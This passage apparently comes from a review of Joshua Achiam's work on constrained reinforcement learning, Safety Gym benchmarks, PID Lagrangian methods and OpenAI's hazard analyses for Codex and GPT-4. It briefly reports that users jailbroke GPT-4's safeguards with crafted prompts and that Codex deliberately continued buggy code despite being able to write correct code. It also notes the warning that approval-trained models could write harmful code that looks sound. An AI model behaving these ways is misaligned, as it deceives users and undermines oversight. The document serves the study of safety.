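| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
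| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

CPO kept most of PPO's return but removed only about 40% of its excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO ranked below them despite its higher return because the ranking puts the cost limit first.

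The Lagrangian methods did best with the Point robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with a violation of 0.014. With Doggo, they met or nearly met the cost limit but earned almost no return, even though Doggo trained for 100 million steps and the other robots for 10 million. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and complete the tasks with Doggo, so the robot was not too hard to control. CPO earned a return with Doggo, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's.

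The paper states that its results contradict those of 2017, and OpenAI announced that they overturned "a previous result in the field", on which Achiam had been the lead author. In his thesis, Achiam thanks Amodei for challenging him to "discard broken ideas, and embrace truth revealed by experiment".

### Why CPO did worse

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. But they had also changed the set-up by leaving out the failure predictor that CPO used for cost shaping in 2017. They tuned the settings by hand and warned that this tuning did not show the best each algorithm could do.

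The missing predictor is probably a minor cause, since CPO still came close to the limit on both ant tasks in the 2017 test without it. Three seeds per environment are few, but the averages cover 54 runs per algorithm, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The code matters more. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared their own implementations with OpenAI's. On four navigation tasks with the Point and Car robots, CPO's cost averaged 2.8 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.5 times with the newer code, while TRPO-Lagrangian's averaged 0.9 and 1.1 times. OpenAI's implementation therefore accounts for much of the gap between the two methods, though CPO still exceeded the limit on all four tasks with the newer code. The newer CPO was also more cautious, and its return on the two Button tasks was much lower.

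The remaining overshoot is consistent with approximation error. With Point and Car, each CPO update in 2019 used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, each with a different random layout. A batch in the 2017 Point-Circle task contained more than 750 episodes. CPO calculates its penalty coefficient from scratch at each update, so a misleading batch has its full effect, while a Lagrangian coefficient changes gradually, which averages out some of the noise. Ji and colleagues also tested six tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, with no cluttered layout, and their version of CPO met the limit on all of them.

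### PID control of the penalty

The penalty in the Lagrangian method still reacted late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated this as a control engineering problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The algorithm measures cost and adjusts the penalty coefficient, much as a thermostat measures temperature and adjusts the heating. The ordinary Lagrangian update adds up past deviations from the limit, which engineers call integral control. Integral control tends to overshoot and oscillate when used alone.

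PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. With $J_k$ for the cost at update $k$ and $d$ for the limit, the new penalty coefficient is

$$\nu_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big),$$

where

$$\Delta_k = J_k - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max(0,\ J_k - J_{k-1}).$$

The three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method.

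Suppose the limit is 25, both $K_P$ and $K_I$ are 0.01, and the cost falls from 45 to 20 over four updates.

| Cost | Excess | Sum of excesses | Penalty, integral only | Penalty, integral and proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 15 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 20 | −5 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The integral penalty is still rising at the third update, when the cost has fallen almost to the limit. At the fourth, the cost is within the limit but the penalty is close to its peak, so the agent gives up reward to lower the cost further. Adding the proportional term makes the penalty strong immediately, and the combined penalty peaks one update sooner and drops faster.

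The derivative term adds to the penalty only when cost rises. If cost next rises by 4 to 24, still within the limit, a $K_D$ of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the penalty. This can slow the rise before the agent exceeds the limit. The term is zero when cost falls, so it never delays an improvement.

Stooke and colleagues also explain mathematically why the proportional term helps. In 1988 John Platt and Alan Barr had shown that the Lagrangian method behaves like a weight on a spring. With the proportional term added, the equation of motion becomes

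$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{T}\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g = 0,$$

where $x$ stands for the policy's parameters, $g(x)$ for the excess cost, $\alpha$ for the learning rate of the penalty and $\beta$ for the strength of the proportional term. The matrix $A$ describes the curvature of the problem and acts like friction. The new term $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{T}$ can add friction in some directions and never removes it in any. The derivation assumes smooth, continuous learning and exact gradients, so for a neural network trained on noisy batches it is a guide and not a guarantee.

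The experiments used PPO in four Safety Gym environments, with four runs per setting. Stooke and colleagues varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude and summed the violations over each training run. Adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 reduced that sum in all four environments whenever $K_I$ was below 0.1. A very high $K_I$ could also stop the oscillations without a proportional term, but it made the penalty jump between extremes and lowered the return. In Doggo's Button task at level 1, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

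They also made the gains easier to choose. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct penalty also becomes ten times larger, so gains that worked before no longer do. They fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With the Point robot, learning was then almost identical whether they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten.

Stooke and colleagues called their results a new state of the art on Safety Gym. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2019, because their policy network had a memory and their limits for Doggo in the main experiments ranged from 50 to 200 instead of 25. Their own runs with and without the proportional term are much more closely comparable, and they support the claim that the term reduces violations.

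### Which findings have held up

Safety Gym connected to the MuJoCo simulator through software that lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues at Peking University built Safety-Gymnasium as its successor. It keeps the original robots and tasks and adds new robots, camera input and multi-agent tasks. Their library of algorithms also lets researchers compare CPO with three Lagrangian methods in the same code. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's final cost was within the limit.

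| Algorithm | Navigation tasks (of 20) | Speed-limit tasks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| PID Lagrangian (with PPO) | 9 | 6 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both build on TRPO, and they stayed within the safety limit equally often on the navigation tasks. The advantage of Lagrangian methods over CPO in 2019 therefore came partly from implementation. PPO-Lagrangian did better than either, though it earned very little reward on some tasks where it was safe.

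Results from other benchmarks differ on which methods are safest. *GUARD* (2023) ranks Lagrangian methods first, followed by CPO and its relatives, the same order as in 2019. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which uses industrial planning problems, places both CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian among the most stable methods. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian methods stay above the limit, and CPO is near or above it. It is fairly safe to say that CPO often exceeds its limit on navigation tasks, but the general claim that Lagrangian methods are safer has not held up.

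The 2017 criticism that Lagrangian methods stray from the limit during training has held up better. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) trained ten algorithms on eight tasks with five seeds each. CPO finished above the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian finished within it but accumulated more violations during training than the other methods that finished within it. Ji and colleagues saw wider swings in PPO-Lagrangian than in CPO, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports oscillation around the limit.

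Milosevic and colleagues blame CPO's overshoot partly on noisy cost estimates and partly on the fact that the limit has no effect until the policy is close to it. Their successor to CPO, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance, so that a policy near the limit counts as very far away. This shortens steps towards the limit but not steps that leave the cost unchanged. If estimation errors still push the policy over the limit, the algorithm minimises cost until the cost falls to 80% of the limit. C-TRPO finished within the limit, with a return close to the best in the comparison.

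The evidence for PID control is more mixed. Ji and colleagues found that PID spent less of its training far above the cost limit than PPO-Lagrangian, with similar rewards. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared PID with the ordinary update on eight tasks, with ten seeds and two cost limits per task. Neither was consistently better, and the better method could change with the limit. However, they used a proportional gain of only 0.0001 and no derivative term. With an excess cost of 20, that gain adds 0.002 to the penalty, so their result is weak evidence about the stronger control that Stooke and colleagues recommended.

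The PID gains are hard to choose. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering the derivative gain from 1 to 0.001 raised the Car robot's average cost on the Push task from 35 to 121, but on the Button task a gain of 1 was the worst of the three values tried. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept costs steady near their limits. Stooke and colleagues considered only a single combined cost, so their finding that PID is robust may not extend to several costs.

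Even so, the proportional idea appears in newer work. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add to the penalty a correction that grows with the current excess, as the proportional term does. Their algorithm uses the cost gradient to set the correction's strength, making it weak when a small change in the policy greatly changes the cost, to avoid overshooting, and strong when the cost barely responds. They report that it returns to safety faster than existing Lagrangian and penalty methods.

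### Learned costs in language models

The best-known use of the 2019 proposal to learn costs from people is in language models. Josef Dai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Safety-Gymnasium, published *Safe RLHF* in 2023. They asked people to judge a model's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They used the Lagrangian method to fine-tune a language model for helpfulness while limiting the average predicted harm. Ji and colleagues cite the work among studies showing that constrained reinforcement learning can make language models less toxic.

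*Safe RLHF* supports the claim that algorithms can learn usable costs from human judgements. It does not test the conjecture that a cost learned for one task will carry over to another. As with CPO, the limit applies only to an average, so a model can satisfy it and still give some harmful answers.

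## From hazard analysis to OpenAI's model reports

In the last chapter of his 2021 thesis, Achiam concedes that Safety Gym cannot show whether a system is safe to deploy. The benchmark's hazards are crude versions of those in robotics, and it omits most of the hazards that AI systems create in other fields. He thought the remedy was to use methods from older branches of engineering, and by then he was working with colleagues at OpenAI who were applying those methods to language models.

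### What other engineers know

Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers share a systematic way of dealing with danger, and Achiam argues that most AI safety researchers don't know it. In their terms, a loss is harm that has happened, and a hazard is a condition likely to cause a loss if uncontrolled. Risk combines the severity of an incident with its frequency, and a safety requirement is a condition the system must meet before engineers count a risk as controlled. In a chemical plant, for example, a burned worker is a loss, a corroded valve is a hazard, and a maximum pressure is a safety requirement.

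Safety work continues throughout a system's life. Engineers look for hazards early, assign requirements to parts of the system, hold safety reviews before major decisions and then verify the safety claims. They treat safety as a property of the whole system because components that each work correctly can still cause an accident together. Achiam calls the rules for this work "written in blood" because engineers learned them over decades of trial and error.

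He finds many important ideas in AI safety papers but no roadmap for making a real product safe. He makes partial exceptions for Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who had proposed standard documentation for models, and for Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who had proposed internal audits. Unless the field changes course, he expects it to waste effort reinventing known methods while preventable accidents happen.

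His proposal is "safety infrastructure", by which he means shared hazard analysis procedures, datasets, classifiers and tests for particular uses of AI. He gives the example of a system that answers medical questions. The best constrained reinforcement learning algorithm in the world could not make its advice reliable if nobody had first assembled a standard body of correct medical data and a way to score answers. (A footnote credits GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as co-author of the thesis's final paragraph.)

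The comparison with older industries was still current five years later, when David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Achiam was arguing against a view he had met among some alignment researchers. They reason that specifying what an AI system should do is so hard that the old methods of specification probably won't work, and that researchers should look for something else. He calls this throwing out the baby with the bathwater, though he grants that few people hold the extreme form of the view.

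The sceptics have a point. An engineer can write down the pressure a valve must withstand, but nobody can write down every acceptable answer to every question, and a learning system may follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The usual alternative is to train a model on people's judgements of its output, but that can fail too. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a highly capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. If neither written rules nor human approval is reliable on its own, there is a case for adding external checks like those used in other fields of engineering.

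### The hazards of Codex

The model in that paper was Codex, which OpenAI made by further training GPT language models on public code from GitHub. The largest version had 12 billion parameters and solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each. A separate production version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Chen and colleagues published a hazard analysis alongside these results, partly to encourage other research teams to do the same. They considered how severe and likely each harm was, and who would suffer it.

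One of the main risks was over-reliance. Codex could suggest code that looked correct but did not do what the user wanted, and a novice might not notice. Chen and colleagues expected over-reliance to become harder to guard against as models improved, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

They tested some hazards directly. They asked Codex to write code that creates encryption keys, collected about 30,000 samples and counted settings as insecure only if experts agree that they are, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. Models of every size often chose insecure settings, and the larger ones were not clearly better. They also asked Codex to complete a function named "gender", and it often assumed that there are only two genders. They judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but this finding is about the 2021 models and should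 not be applied to later ones.

### The 2022 framework

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) explains the method behind this work. Heidy Khlaaf and Pamela Mishkin wrote it with Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage. Their procedure follows standard safety engineering, with one addition at the start.

That addition is an evaluation of what the model can do. Engineers who assess an ordinary machine already know roughly how it works and how it fails, but nobody knew this about Codex. The team graded tasks by the difficulty of the request, including how abstract it was and how much the program had to keep track of. Codex managed two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It failed at tasks that required several processes to coordinate, and requests on the scale of an aircraft's requirements were far more than it could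 handle. A human expert had to interpret the outputs, so the evaluation was slow and partly subjective.

The next step is to define the losses. Standard severity scales did not cover the kinds of harm that a language model can cause, so the team defined four:

- direct harm, such as injury, damage to property or the denial of an important service;
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation;
- discriminatory harm;
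- errors of judgement with real consequences, such as those that follow from false medical information.

False information counts only if it leads to harm, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count. The team also set four levels of severity, from catastrophic (1), which includes death, to minor (4), which means no lasting harm.

Analysts then search for hazards in areas including applications, alignment, system design, law, security and the economy. They record each hazard's possible triggers and consequences, and rate its probability from frequent (A) to improbable (E), using a US Department of Defense standard as a guide. The severity and probability ratings together determine who may accept the risk.

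| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| 3: major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
| 4: minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means the company must halt operations and fix the problem immediately. "Senior decision" means upper management must accept or reject the risk. "Review" means the risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it.

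Finally, analysts choose controls, rate the hazard again and decide how to verify that the controls work. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend keeping the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the safety benefit of each further control against its cost. Some controls were available immediately, such as limits on how many requests a user can make, output filters, and highlighting to remind programmers which code the model wrote. Others, such as training models to ask about unclear requests, needed research.

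The ratings depend heavily on the capability evaluation. For example, the team rated the hazard that hostile groups might use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. Coding models have since become far more capable, so the rating is out of date. Khlaaf and colleagues had foreseen this and called for continuous evaluation.

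They also rated this hazard 3E once controls were in place, which is hard to justify. Limiting the number of requests might make a weapon harder to build, but it would not make the weapon less deadly. The change makes no practical difference, since both ratings require only a management review.

### One hazard from start to finish

Codex learned to continue code by imitating its training data, in which buggy code often follows buggy code. If a programmer using Copilot already has a small bug in their code, Codex may therefore add more, even if it is able to write a correct continuation. The resulting program could be insecure and expose its users' data.

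Chen and colleagues had measured this tendency in 2021. They took 30 programming problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

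Chen and colleagues concluded that the model was misaligned and not merely incompetent, since it did better after correct examples. Buggy examples might instead have confused the model because they are unusual, but the researchers thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

In the 2022 framework, Khlaaf and colleagues listed the hazard under alignment and rated it 2B: critical and probable. By their own table, that means stopping operations. They proposed three controls:

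1. run tools that scan the suggested code for errors and security flaws;
2. train the model specifically to block malicious suggestions;
3. document the model's limitations for users.

With these in place, they lowered the rating to 2C, a risk that upper management may accept. They would verify the improvement by having testers try to provoke the failure and by asking people to evaluate the model's output.

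The outcome depends entirely on the drop from "probable" to "occasional", which the team did not support with any measurement. They acknowledged that the effect of each control on the ratings was still an open question. The scanning tools were also known to be limited, because formal verification, which can prove that a program meets its specification, was not practical for Python or the other languages Codex mainly wrote. The 2C rating is best read as an illustration of the method, and the paper records no management decision about it.

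The experiment partly supports the sceptics Achiam had criticised. Telling Codex to write correct code did not solve the problem, and larger models did no better at ignoring the bugs. But hazard analysis can use safeguards that don't depend on the model obeying instructions, such as scanners that check the code after it is written and highlighting that reminds the programmer to look again at a suggestion. Hazard analysis can still miss a hazard that nobody thought of, as a learned cost function can.

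### Achiam's part in the work

Achiam's role in the Codex work is unclear from the published credits. He is one of the 2021 paper's 58 authors, whose individual contributions are not listed. The 2022 paper lists Khlaaf and Mishkin as primary authors and doesn't describe what the other three contributed. The framework closely resembles the procedures Achiam called for in his thesis, but this doesn't show that he originated it. In the thesis he thanks Khlaaf among the colleagues who taught or inspired him, so she may have influenced him rather than the reverse.

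OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), on the language model it released that year, gives more specific credits. Achiam appears in three lists: model safety, with 26 names; safety and policy evaluations, with 24; and OpenAI's adversarial testers, the employees who tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI names the people who led parts of the project under "core contributors", and Achiam is not listed there. Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang jointly led the work on refusals and model safety, and Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao led the safety evaluations.

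Researchers nevertheless often cite the report as "Achiam et al.", which makes him look like its lead author. His name comes first because OpenAI sorted its author lists alphabetically. OpenAI asks readers to cite the report as "OpenAI (2023)".

Some of the Codex work carried over to GPT-4. Mishkin led the evaluation of over-reliance, and Krueger co-led the system card, the part of the report that describes the model's risks and OpenAI's measures against them.

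The model safety work also used reinforcement learning. OpenAI had GPT-4 classify answers using a human-written rubric, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. During training, GPT-4 earned a reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. This puts safety into the reward, whereas Achiam had argued in his thesis for a separate cost with a limit. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. Users could still get around the safeguards with specially written prompts, so OpenAI also recommended monitoring for abuse after release. The lists do not show which parts of this work Achiam did.

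Achiam's disputes over safety at OpenAI began before any of these reports. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety, according to *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026). Achiam said this happened in 2018, as Musk was leaving OpenAI, but Musk denied it in his own testimony.
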